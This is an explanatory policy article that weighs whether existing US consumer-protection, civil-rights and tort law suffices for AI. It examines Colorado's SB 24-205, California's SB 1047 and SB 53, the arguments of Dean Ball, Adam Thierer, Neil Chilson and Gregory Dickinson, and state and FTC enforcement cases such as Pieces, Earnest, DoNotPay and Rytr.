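# Dean Ball, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson on whether existing consumer-protection law suffices for AI

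## What do consumer-protection laws already forbid, and what would the new AI laws add?

Consumer-protection law in the United States forbids businesses to deceive or unfairly injure the people they deal with. The main federal rule is in the Federal Trade Commission Act, and every state has a counterpart, known as a UDAP statute (for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices"). The state's attorney general (AG), who can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf, usually enforces it. These laws are technology-neutral, meaning they apply whatever tool a business uses, so a company that cheats customers with a chatbot breaks the same law as one that cheats them with a brochure. State legislatures have nonetheless taken up many bills written specifically for AI. The main disputes were over two bills from 2024. Colorado's SB 24-205 dealt with AI in decisions such as hiring and lending,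 and California's SB 1047 dealt with the danger that the most powerful AI models might help cause a catastrophe.

Dean Ball, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson oppose many of these laws. Ball writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and was formerly a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. He became Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI in July 2026, two years after the Colorado and California bills, and remains a non-resident fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, according to *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (Graves and Bodach, 2026). Thierer is a resident senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and co-wrote its *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026). Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC),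 which enforces the federal rule, according to the International Center for Law & Economics profile *Neil Chilson*.

Ball, Thierer and Chilson argue in part that fraud, deception and discrimination are already illegal, whether or not AI is involved. Their critics answer that existing laws miss some harms and reach others too late. The strength of either argument may well depend on the harm, since a person denied a loan by a faulty algorithm and the victims of an AI-assisted weapon need quite different things from the law.

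### How a consumer-protection case works

A UDAP case can rest on deception or unfairness. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

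Many complaints about AI clearly meet this test. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* (2025) gives examples of advertising that may be unlawful in the state: claiming that a system has an ability it lacks, presenting human work as the work of AI (or the reverse), and claiming without basis that a system is accurate or free from bias. Restricting baseless claims has some preventive effect because it gives firms a reason to test a product before advertising it as unbiased, but it gives no such reason to firms that don't make that claim.

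Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. Suppose a landlord's screening software confuses applicants who share a name and reports one person's eviction as another's. Losing an apartment is a substantial injury. The applicant cannot avoid it, because she doesn't know what the software reported or even that the landlord used it. The vendor may argue that fast, cheap screening also benefits tenants, but that argument is weak if checking birth dates would have caught most of the errors at trivial cost. The practice can be unfair even if nobody lied. The words "likely to cause" also mean that the FTC can in principle act before anyone is hurt, though it must first find out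 about the practice and show that injury is probable.

State laws follow the federal model only loosely. Some forbid deception but have no general ban on unfairness, and many exempt industries, such as insurance, that have their own regulator. Most let both injured consumers and the state attorney general sue. California's Unfair Competition Law is one of the broader ones. As the California Attorney General's Office reads it, a use of AI may be unfair if its negative effects outweigh its utility, if it offends public policy, if it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", or if it causes substantial injury. This notion of unfairness is older and looser than the federal one, and does not depend on whether consumers could have avoided the harm. Breaking any other federal, state or local law also violates the Unfair Competition Law, and a business can be liable under it for supplying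 an AI product that it knows, or should know, customers will use to break the law. Colorado's Consumer Protection Act is narrower. It has a long list of forbidden practices, including a catch-all for unfair or deceptive conduct that is knowing or reckless.

An investigation often starts with complaints from the public. The AG can then serve a civil investigative demand, which orders a company to hand over documents, answer written questions or give testimony before any lawsuit. If the evidence supports a case, the AG can settle or go to court, and can seek an injunction to stop the practice, restitution for customers who lost money, and civil penalties. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $2,500 in California and $20,000 in Colorado, so a company that deceived 10,000 Californians could in theory owe $25 million. State AGs have more power to impose penalties than the FTC, which usually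 cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general federal ban.

### Civil-rights law and tort law

Ball, Thierer and Chilson often cite consumer-protection law alongside civil-rights law and tort law. These laws have different tests and different plaintiffs, and one may cover a harm that another does not.

In a civil-rights case, the plaintiff may show that a business treated people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. Under some statutes, the plaintiff need only show disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantaged one group more than others without adequate justification, regardless of intent. The landlord's software described above might be unfair under a UDAP statute without being discriminatory, if it confuses people of every group equally often. A hiring tool can screen out disabled applicants even if its vendor makes no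 false claims about it. The California Attorney General's Office points to a 2023 ruling by the state's Supreme Court that matters to companies that sell hiring software, because under it agents that carry out discriminatory screening for an employer may themselves be liable to the applicants. The office also notes that federal credit laws already require lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down, including when AI made the decision.

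Tort law mostly involves private suits for compensation. The usual claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person would take in the circumstances. The plaintiff must prove that the failure caused actual harm, and courts are often reluctant to award damages in these cases for purely financial loss. The California advisory mentions tort in one sentence, warning that businesses may be liable for harm if they use AI negligently. Yet tort is probably the most relevant existing law for catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or extreme damage. Someone hurt in an AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid may never have bought anything from the AI company or read its advertising, and may not belong to any group the attacker targeted.

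### Colorado's SB 24-205

Colorado's governor signed SB 24-205 on May 17, 2024, and its main duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026. Colorado has since repealed and replaced it. *Colorado's Mile High AI Act* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn the week before the signing, called SB 24-205 the most comprehensive AI-specific state law and "effectively an anti-discrimination law".

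The act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), applied mainly to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected someone's access to, or terms for, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A substantial factor was any AI output that assisted in the decision and was capable of altering its outcome. Gibson Dunn thought it unclear what "assisting" and "capable" would mean in practice. The act excluded spreadsheets, calculators and many chatbots, among other tools, but only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision, a condition that removed most of the exclusions' effect.

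The Colorado act targeted algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact, through the use of an AI system, that disfavors people on the basis of a protected characteristic. Read literally, the word "unlawful" leaves it largely to other laws to determine which outcomes are forbidden. The act added duties for the developer, who builds the system, and the deployer, the business that uses it on customers, applicants or staff. Both had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. "Consumer" meant any Colorado resident, so job applicants counted.

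Developers had to give deployers documentation on the system's training data, its limitations, how they had tested it for discrimination, and how to use and monitor it. They also had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems and how they managed the risks. If a developer learned that a system had caused or probably caused discrimination, the developer had 90 days to tell the attorney general and all known deployers.

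The act required more of deployers. They had to run a risk-management program, for which the act cited frameworks including one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. They had to complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards, every year and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. Before a decision, they had to tell the person that AI would play a part in it. If the decision went against that person, they had to explain the principal reasons and AI's part in it, and offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to notify the AG. Some businesses with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the program, the assessment and the public statement, but not from the duty of care, the notices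 or the appeals.

Only the Colorado attorney general could enforce the AI act, using the state's existing Consumer Protection Act. The General Assembly made violating the AI act a deceptive trade practice under that law. Gibson Dunn wondered whether this might let injured consumers sue too, since they can sue over other deceptive practices, but the enacted text fairly plainly rules out private suits. A company that complied with the listed duties was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption. A company also had a defense if it found and cured a violation through user feedback, testing or internal review while otherwise following a recognized risk framework.

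The older laws and the AI act had the same enforcer and belonged to the same statute book, so it is a little misleading to describe the choice in Colorado as one between consumer-protection law and AI law. The older laws are enforced after a violation or harm has occurred, while the AI act, SB 24-205, imposed preventive duties that applied before any harm. If an employer uses AI to sort résumés, enforcing the older laws requires someone to suspect that the tool is discriminating, and a rejected applicant seldom has any way to know. Under SB 24-205, the employer would have broken the law by failing to write an impact assessment, even if the tool was fair. The AG could also have demanded the assessment without first having grounds to suspect anything. Supporters of the act can accurately call this the only realistic way to discover hidden discrimination, and opponents can accurately call it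 a penalty for missing paperwork where no one was hurt.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered versions of those models made by further large-scale training at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but not the dollar amounts. The bill did not address loans or job applications.

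The bill addressed "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human oversight, does things that would be serious crimes if a person did them; and other comparably serious harms. It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

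Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. It had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It also had to undergo yearly outside audits from 2026, report safety incidents to the AG within 72 hours, and protect whistleblowers. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

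The AG could have sued for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the threshold, the maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Injunctions had no such condition, so the AG could have sought one over a missing or inadequate safety protocol before any harm occurred. The bill also allowed for damages, including punitive damages. Reasonable care is a tort standard that normally comes up after an accident, but the bill in effect applied it before release. Courts were to consider, among other things, how a developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors.

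Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, as the Los Angeles Times reported that day in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by size, when smaller specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. (Colorado's act did base its coverage on the decision at stake.) He also agreed with the bill's author that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so his reasons do not suggest that he thought existing law was enough.

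A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes the law as "commonsense guardrails". SB 53 relies on disclosure, requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the state, and the attorney general enforces it through civil penalties. It drops SB 1047's shutdown requirement, mandatory audits and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. New York and Illinois have since passed broadly similar frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

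## What do Ball, Thierer and Chilson argue?

Ball argues from existing law in more detail than Thierer or Chilson, and he directs the argument at bills like Colorado's SB 24-205. In a February 2025 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he listed ten other states that were considering something similar. He grants that algorithms sometimes discriminate, and calls some of the research on it "quite damning". His objection is to the remedy, and it rests on four premises:

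- Consumer-protection and civil-rights law already makes the harm illegal.
- The harm comes to light, either in testing or after a business has started using the system.
- Enforcing existing law at that point is remedy enough.
- The preventive duties in the new bills would cost more than they would save.

### Ball on algorithmic discrimination

Ball argues that the discrimination these bills target is already illegal. He writes that the bills are novel mainly in their timing, because they try to stop discrimination before it happens. Colorado's act supports his argument, since its definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only what was already unlawful. The state has since moved closer to his position with a replacement law, SB 26-189. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and applies the state's existing anti-discrimination laws from January 1, 2027, according to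 the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

Ball offers much less evidence that the harm comes to light. One of his two main examples is police use of face recognition, which is hardly a consumer-protection matter. The Washington Post surveyed police departments and found eight false arrests that followed a mistaken match. Prosecutors dropped the charges in all eight cases. Ball sets the eight against thousands of arrests. He knows of no study comparing AI-assisted false arrests with ordinary ones, but he would bet that the AI systems make fewer mistakes. He may be right, but an arrest is about as visible as an algorithm's error can get, because the person arrested knows it happened and has every reason to contest it.

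Ball's other example supports his argument less well. Hospitals used a machine-learning system to recommend how much care patients should get. Because the system had learned from historical data in which hospitals spent less on Black patients, it recommended less care for them. Ball calls this poor design and asks whether it justifies European-style regulation of the whole American economy. But a patient who gets too little care because of such a system, like a rejected job applicant, seldom has any way to know. Somebody eventually found the problem in this case, but that doesn't show that such problems are usually found, and remedies that depend on discovery can't help when they aren't.

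The cost premise relies on an estimate by the Center for European Policy Studies, a think tank, of what the European Union's AI Act would cost businesses. As Ball reports it, compliance could add as much as 17 percent to a company's spending on AI, though 5 to 15 percent is more typical. A firm that spends $200,000 a year on AI would therefore pay at most $34,000 more, and typically between $10,000 and $30,000, whatever its other costs. The estimate predates ChatGPT, and Ball thinks general-purpose models could raise the cost because a business can use them in so many ways.

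To support applying a European cost estimate to American state bills, Ball points out that the bills and the AI Act require similar impact assessments, and that Virginia's bill exempted some systems in nearly the same words as the European law. These similarities make the comparison reasonable, though similar wording doesn't guarantee similar costs. A bigger weakness is that he has no figure for the benefits. He calls them "modest" and accepts that reasonable people can disagree with his conclusion that the costs outweigh them.

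Some of the cost would come from uncertainty about what the law covers. An employer might have ChatGPT filter résumés and then choose among the remaining applicants herself, or a social network's software might show her job advertisement mostly to young men. Ball says "we have very little idea" whether AI would count as a "substantial factor" in the decision in either case. A business in that position may do the paperwork just to be safe.

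Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* gives a longer example. The owner of a small dental practice asks a powerful new model to help with invoices and routine forms. Within seconds it completes the forms, then designs a system that could cut the office's paperwork time by 80 percent. In less than a minute, it has also studied the patient records, predicted each patient's future dental needs, and built a pricing model that could raise revenue by 11 to 14 percent.

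The dentist now has to ask whether the plan could materially affect the cost or terms of care for any protected group, even though she intends no discrimination. Ball thinks it probably could, so she must write a risk-management plan and an impact assessment. The assessment begins with the system's purpose and intended uses, which she doesn't yet know. She could learn them by trying the model in her practice, but she has to write the assessment first. If she asks the model to draft her compliance documents, that use might need an assessment too. Ball expects larger firms to respond by centralizing decisions about AI, monitoring how employees use it, and keeping an approved plan long after they should have changed it.

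The example is a good argument against requiring assessments of general-purpose assistants, but a weaker one than it seems against assessing particular decisions. Filling in forms probably wouldn't trigger the law by itself, but the pricing model would. That model is a statistical model that does one job, much like the older systems for which Ball thinks assessments are defensible. Colorado's exemption for some small businesses might also have spared a small dental practice the assessment. One reader commented under the essay that it would be irresponsible to change a business this much without understanding the system, and that requiring no checks at all seemed bad.

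Ball makes a substantial concession about the older systems. He imagines a bank that trains a simple model on its past loans to predict who will repay. Past lending reflects past discrimination (until 1974, he notes, a bank could refuse a woman a loan unless a man co-signed), so the model may learn to repeat it. The bank has one purpose in mind and is already spending a good deal of time and money. Ball writes that making it stop and check for discrimination is "by no means wholly unsound".

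Ball proposes amending the bills to exempt generative foundation models such as ChatGPT completely and to define algorithmic discrimination by intent instead of unequal effects. Both changes would cut a lot of paperwork. But depending on the drafting, the exemption might let the bank avoid an assessment by giving the same lending decisions to a chatbot. The intent test would exclude the hospital system, since Ball blames bad data and not a wish to discriminate. He notes that people could still bring disparate-impact suits under older laws. But they might never find out that a system had disadvantaged them.

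### Ball on SB 1047 and catastrophic risk

Ball opposed SB 1047 for reasons unrelated to consumer-protection law. In early 2024 the economics blog Marginal Revolution published his objections as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. He wrote that the bill would make developers guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no "hazardous capability", though nobody can guarantee how other people will use a general-purpose tool. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had risked jail over crimes committed with their computers. He also thought the bill could make it nearly impossible to release the most advanced models openly, because developers would need to monitor users and be able to cut them off.

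Ball was writing about an early version. The bill that reached the governor required reasonable care, a much weaker standard than a guarantee, so that objection lost some of its force. A year later, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objected more broadly to holding developers liable in negligence when a customer misuses a model and hurts someone else. He compared AI to electricity and the telephone. The victim of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he argued that if AI comes to underlie most economic activity, its makers can't answer for everything people do with it. The comparison has a weakness, which he half acknowledges. The industries he has in mind are protected from lawsuits, but many of them, as he notes, are also among the most heavily regulated in America.

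Ball does not welcome lawsuits against AI companies under existing law. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he says that tort law probably already applies to AI and that courts are still working out how. He points to a suit against Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed, and to one against Character.AI over a Florida boy's suicide. He sees a serious danger to the industry because judges could greatly expand liability without a vote by any legislature. He thinks leaving the law alone is the riskiest option for AI developers.

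Ball also doubts that liability prevents catastrophes. He argues that the possible losses are so extreme that managers tend to ignore them instead of paying for precautions. He thus makes a large exception to the claim that remedies after the harm suffice. His four premises are about discrimination in areas like hiring and lending, and extending them to an AI-assisted pandemic would misrepresent him.

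In his framework paper, Ball addresses the argument that most malicious uses of AI are already illegal. He agrees that the police and the courts should enforce those laws, and expects this to remain the main way of dealing with AI-enabled crime. But if criminals use AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day and the law covers only the frauds, investigators must pursue each one while the developer has little obligation to make the next 10,000 harder. Ball calls it "fundamentally unjust" to leave the whole burden to government and taxpayers. He even accepts that some businesses should have to assess risks before using AI, though he thinks regulators would do better to set measurable standards than to demand more paperwork.

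He proposes a voluntary scheme for the most advanced developers. A legislature would create a commission to license private regulators, which would write safety and security standards and audit each participating developer every year. In return, the developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose that immunity if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. If the commission revoked a private regulator's license, every developer under that regulator would also lose its immunity. This rule is meant to stop companies from choosing the most lenient regulator. Consumer-protection and civil-rights liability would not change.

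The public would therefore get yearly audits before any harm occurs, and in exchange, victims of misuse would give up a claim against the developer that they may or may not have today. Ball suggests that a legislature could soften this by removing the immunity, or reducing it to a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, if property damage reaches $500 million or deaths pass some threshold. Tort law would then remain available for the disasters that SB 1047 was about, although he says it deters them poorly.

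Ball supports some disclosure rules too. His liability essay calls for developers to publish at least basic information on a model's training, reliability, security and test results, so that customers can judge what they are buying. But he is wary of the word "transparency". Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), his survey of that January's state bills, gives examples of heavy demands made under this label. One New York bill would make developers of generative AI list the web address of every source of training data. Another would make health insurers hand over the algorithms and training data of the AI they use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and an insurer using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could hardly comply.

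The survey also shows that much of his opposition has nothing to do with existing law. He does argue that existing law makes the deepfake and data-protection rules in Florida's proposed "AI Bill of Rights" largely redundant. But he objects to rules on algorithmic pricing, where a seller's software uses customer data to set prices, because he thinks states shouldn't regulate something so basic at all. He accepts some new law on child safety. He calls the age checks in one Florida chatbot bill fine but too broad, and recommends a Washington bill as a better starting point. He wants a federal law that broadly preempts state rules. He says his own proposal is narrower than many but would still have displaced almost every bill he describes.

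### Thierer on existing law and a national market

Thierer applies the argument from existing law more broadly than Ball but explains it less. Thierer (2025) mainly proposes a federal moratorium on new AI regulation in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, which he sent to a House working group that April. He lists the remedies that would remain: unfair and deceptive practices law, civil-rights law, the power to recall products, and common-law claims in court. He writes that these would "cover any harms" from AI, and he makes no exception for harms that are hard to detect or too large to compensate. He made a similar argument about a Texas bill, writing in a post quoted in R Street Institute's *Consumer group finds flaws in ‘woke’ Texas AI bill* that discrimination is "already flatly illegal" under state and federal law.

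His underlying principle is that government should regulate what AI systems do, not how companies build them. He credits this approach for the success of the American internet industry, which Congress and the Clinton administration mostly left alone in the 1990s, and he cites federal figures that put the digital economy at 10 percent of GDP in 2022. This history supports light regulation in general, but it is weaker evidence that existing law is enough, because the hands-off policy may have helped the industry whether or not older laws protected its customers.

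In September 2025, Thierer put a more detailed plan to a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (Thierer 2025). He asks Congress to bar states from requiring AI audits or impact assessments to prevent discrimination, while letting them punish harmful uses after the fact under their general laws. He supports this by quoting the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that the state's consumer-protection, anti-discrimination and data-security laws apply to AI as they would in any other context. The passage is good evidence that these laws apply, but it doesn't address whether they are enough.

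Thierer's other main objection is to a patchwork of state laws. By his count, states had introduced more than 900 AI-related bills by the end of March 2025, and many defined terms like "high-risk" and even "artificial intelligence" differently. He thinks small companies would suffer most. *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, published by his employer, the R Street Institute, cites a letter in which small AI developers told Colorado's legislators that the bill would impose "untenable burdens" on startups. Colorado's later difficulties seemed to him to prove the point. In *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation*, he describes a rushed law whose authors were left scrambling to fix it. R Street's *Colorado’s AI law sparks regret* is a little more cautious about existing law, claiming only that civil-rights and consumer-protection laws already address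 "many" of the hypothetical risks.

The patchwork objection is separate from the argument about existing law. A single federal statute with all of Colorado's duties would end the patchwork, but it wouldn't satisfy anybody who thinks the duties themselves are pointless. Thierer seems to recognize this. He told the subcommittee that if there must be preventive rules on discrimination, they should be federal and should use existing civil-rights standards.

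Thierer complained that SB 1047 would have let California regulate companies far beyond its borders, which he considered constitutionally doubtful. He argues that states lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to judge catastrophic risks, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within it should do so instead. He does not argue that fraud or discrimination law would handle a catastrophe. He says Congress could give the two federal bodies more money and authority, and could also consider "light-touch" transparency requirements or tailored liability rules. So Thierer, like Ball, leaves room for new law on the most powerful models. Ball would prefer competing private regulators licensed by the government, because he thinks a central government regulator would be slow, short of money and an easy target for lobbyists.

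### Chilson on competition

Chilson's case is mainly about competition. *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (Chilson, 2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee that April, describes an industry in which challengers keep disrupting the leaders. He cites a survey that counted 2,011 companies in the sector, 578 of them new since the previous year, and the arrival of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He says overregulation is the biggest threat to this competition. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and new ones often can't, so rules written to restrain the leaders may protect them instead. He draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often shape regulation to keep competitors out.

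This is a reason to count the costs of a new AI law carefully, and it supports Ball's premise that preventive duties are expensive. It does not include the claim that consumer-protection law covers the harms, or Ball's other three premises. Chilson treats some existing regulation as part of the problem and urges policymakers to remove old barriers as well as resist new ones, whereas Thierer's comments mostly present the existing rules as a reason to hold off on new ones.

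His figures show that the industry was thriving in early 2025, before Colorado's duties were due to begin, so they can't show how much a law like Colorado's would have slowed it. The argument about compliance costs also applies more to Colorado's law than to SB 1047. A small firm that used AI in hiring could have faced Colorado's paperwork, whereas SB 1047 applied only to models that few startups could afford to train or adapt.

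### Dickinson's scholarly version

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, offers the fullest academic defense of relying on existing law. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators tend to panic over new technology and that general legal principles usually cope with it. His favorite example is the elevator. Courts dealt with early accidents by asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care, as they would for any other hazard. Legislatures then added detailed rules, some of them silly, such as New York's ban on women operating elevators before seven in the morning. This history shows that specific laws can age badly. But the early statutes also covered brakes and the strength of ropes, and Dickinson doesn't show that negligence suits alone would have made elevators as safe.

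He is more persuasive on AI and defamation. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law can apply even when a machine makes up the statement, because it has never required the defendant to have composed the words. The plaintiff must show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, usually through at least negligence. An AI company could be at fault for a defective design, or for leaving the statement up after learning that it was false. Dickinson takes a similar view of "dark patterns", website designs that trick people into choices they didn't mean to make. A fake countdown timer, for example, is a misrepresentation, which UDAP statutes already forbid.

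Dickinson admits that physical accidents can be harder. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. The cause may lie in a neural network that no engineer can fully explain, and an injured person who can't identify a mistake can't easily prove negligence. He sets out several responses. Courts could leave the injured person to bear the loss and let people insure themselves. They could impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. They could presume carelessness from the kind of accident and make the company rebut that presumption, a doctrine that was useful in litigation over Toyotas that accelerated by themselves. Or they could compare the AI's safety record with the average for humans and other AI systems doing the same task.

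These options differ greatly in who pays. Saying that existing law can handle the case therefore means that judges have familiar tools to choose from, not that a given victim would win. Dickinson accepts that uncertainty because he trusts courts more than legislatures. A court has a real dispute with known facts, while a legislature has to guess and may write its guess into a statute that is hard to repeal. Borrowing Thierer's phrase "permissionless innovation", he concludes that the law should respond to injuries once they occur rather than require approval beforehand.

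Ball could accept most of this for a business that uses AI on its customers, but he fears the process Dickinson recommends when it is applied to the companies that build the most advanced models. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first real standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived, and Ball thinks a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

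## What have enforcement under existing law and Colorado's AI statute shown so far?

Attorneys general in at least four states have published advisories on how existing law applies to AI. Massachusetts issued one in April 2024, California and New Jersey followed in 2025, and Connecticut did so in February 2026. Thierer quoted the Massachusetts position to Congress. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection* applies the state's consumer-protection law to much more than false advertising. The office considers it unfair or deceptive to sell an AI system that is defective for its advertised purpose, or one that worked in testing but fails in real conditions. A business that breaks the state's anti-discrimination law may also be breaking its consumer-protection law. A company can't escape either law by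 calling its system a black box.

An advisory sets out the attorney general's legal position, which a court may reject. The Massachusetts court decisions the office cites date from 1983 to 2012, and none was about AI. The advisory also doesn't fully support Thierer. The office writes that consumers often can't see when a business is using AI and lack the skill and opportunity to test or challenge it, which is a reason to doubt that they will complain.

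### Cases under existing law

Enforcement cases are better evidence than advisories, because the enforcer has to apply the law to a particular company. The earliest prominent state case on generative AI was against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. The Texas Attorney General's Office investigated and found that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and may have deceived hospitals. The office treated this as ordinary deception under the state's UDAP statute.

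Pieces settled in September 2024, agreeing either to explain clearly what its accuracy figures mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024), but Pieces does not appear to have paid anything. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its figure.

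The settlement therefore left open whether the figure was true, and a hospital would have had trouble checking it. Assuming the rate is per summary, the hospital would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries across all its customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. An attorney general's power to demand the company's evidence is useful here, but Texas had a public advertisement to start from.

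The most relevant case for Ball's argument is the one against Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, because it concerned discrimination. Earnest used algorithmic models to decide who got a loan and on what terms. One input was the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that using this rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalized than white ones. It also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and sent rejected applicants inaccurate explanations.

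The office relied on consumer-protection and fair-lending law and based part of its case on disparate impact. No judge ruled on the allegations, but Earnest paid the state $2.5 million, stopped using the college default rate and the immigration rule, and agreed to report regularly on its compliance. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) explains that the company made these promises in an assurance of discontinuance, a formal undertaking that took the place of a court order.

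This is good evidence for Ball's premise that algorithmic discrimination is already illegal, at least in lending. It also complicates his case against preventive duties. The Massachusetts office alleged that Earnest had failed to take reasonable measures against unfair lending, partly because it hadn't tested its models for disparate impact. If courts accepted that theory, lenders in the state would already have to test their models, even without an AI statute. The governance structure and written policies that Earnest had to adopt also closely resemble the risk-management program in Colorado's SB 24-205, although Colorado would have required the program of most deployers in advance, while Massachusetts required it of one company it had accused of violations.

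The office didn't say in its announcement how it caught Earnest. Earnest had used AI-based underwriting since 2014, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). The settlement came eleven years later, which is hardly a sign that enforcement works quickly, though the models may have changed and the discrimination may not have lasted that whole time.

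The FTC announced five AI cases together in September 2024. Three involved deceptive business opportunities, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. These are an old kind of fraud with AI added to the sales pitch. Another case was against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" and paid $193,000 to settle a deception claim that it had never tested whether the service was as good as a human lawyer. The FTC has since changed from Democratic to Republican control, but its new leaders still cite DoNotPay as an example of proper enforcement. There seems to be little disagreement that companies shouldn't lie about what their AI can do.

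The fifth case, against Rytr, turned out differently. Rytr's AI writing assistant had a feature that drafted customer reviews, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. The FTC alleged that Rytr gave customers the means to deceive shoppers, and that selling the feature was also unfair. Rytr settled in December 2024 and accepted a ban on selling any review-writing service, but the FTC set aside the whole order a year later.

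The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a company may be liable for giving others the means to deceive: it supplies deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows (or has reason to know) that a customer will use its product to break the law. The commissioners concluded that the complaint against Rytr fitted none of these. Rytr's tool could help someone draft a real review, and the earlier commission had not alleged that the company knew of any fake review, or even that anyone had published one. The unfairness claim also failed, because the complaint didn't show that substantial injury was likely or that it would outweigh the tool's benefits.

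That reasoning is fairly persuasive. As FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson had argued in dissent in 2024, the original theory would also condemn makers of pencils and printers. But the FTC reopened the case because President Trump, in his AI Action Plan, had told it to look for orders that burden AI innovation. Neither the statute nor the alleged facts had changed. A company that wants to know what existing law requires, or a shopper who wants protection from fake reviews, may have to pay attention to who sits on the commission.

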